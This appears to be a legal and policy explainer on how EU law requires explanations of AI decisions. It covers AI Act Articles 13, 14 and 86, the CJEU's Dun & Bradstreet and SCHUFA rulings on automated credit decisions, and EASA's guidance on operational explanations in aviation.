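Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. They must also describe any features that help explain an output "where applicable", and give information about the input or training data "when appropriate". Those qualifications leave developers room to argue that a system doesn't need to explain individual outputs.

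The information goes to the hospital or bank, which might not pass it on. Article 14 covers the expert more directly. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require any particular kind, so a developer could use source documents, a chart of the inputs or something else.

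These requirements were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for regulated products, but an amendment agreed in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. A hospital buying an AI diagnostic device today therefore cannot rely on Article 13 for an explanation.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask for an explanation. It applies when an organization uses a high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and the person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or rights. The organization must explain the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The article covers most of the listed purposes but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A patient could therefore ask for an explanation of an emergency triage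 decision, but usually not of a scan reading.

Article 86 still formally applies from August 2, 2026, because the postponement covered a different chapter. But the article depends on the postponed rules that define high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

EU data protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result.

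The EU's Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested the agency could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "With two missed payments instead of three, you would have passed." This explains the model's internals, since it describes how the model responds to a change in an input. To use the explanation, the applicant also needs the provenance of the data. If she missed only two payments, she has to find out where the third came from before she can have it corrected.

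The agency also could not refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The court held that a company making such a claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's.

The ruling protects the person affected, not the expert user. It gives a loan officer who doubts a credit score no right to an explanation from the company that produced it. She may benefit indirectly, because a company that has to explain its scores to customers could give her the same explanation.

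The loan officer's involvement could even weaken the customer's claim, because the right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court limited this loophole by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The rule may still not cover a decision if a loan officer seriously reviews each application. The customer would then depend on the officer being shown enough to catch a mistake.

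### Aviation

The AI Act leaves most safety equipment on aircraft to aviation law, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to it directly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in the 2024 Concept Paper mentioned earlier, which is non-binding guidance for developers. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for more detailed specifications based on this work.

Under the concept paper, developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need enough detail to establish how the system behaves in general and why it produced a particular output. This often requires an explanation of the model's internals. Investigators also need recorded data because they arrive after the event.

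EASA wants *operational explanations*, which are for people using the system at work, to be clear, relevant to the task and no more detailed than the user needs. They should help the user judge whether an output is appropriate, and the user should be able to ask for further explanation. The system should also warn the user when it is operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

Suppose a system advises a controller to turn an aircraft 20 degrees to the right. The controller might see the other aircraft on a collision course, the time left before the two get too close, and a warning that the wind data are ten minutes old. An investigator might later receive the complete input data, the software version and an analysis of how the model arrived at 20 degrees instead of 10. This division resembles the argument that users should see sources while developers examine the model, except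 that EASA bases the explanation on each person's task, so a pilot could also receive a simple account of the system's reasoning.

The FDA treats a user's lack of time as a reason to regulate the software as a device, while EASA asks developers to fit the explanation to the time available. Under EASA's approach, a controller with 20 seconds to act might see a single line on the screen and get the fuller explanation in training.
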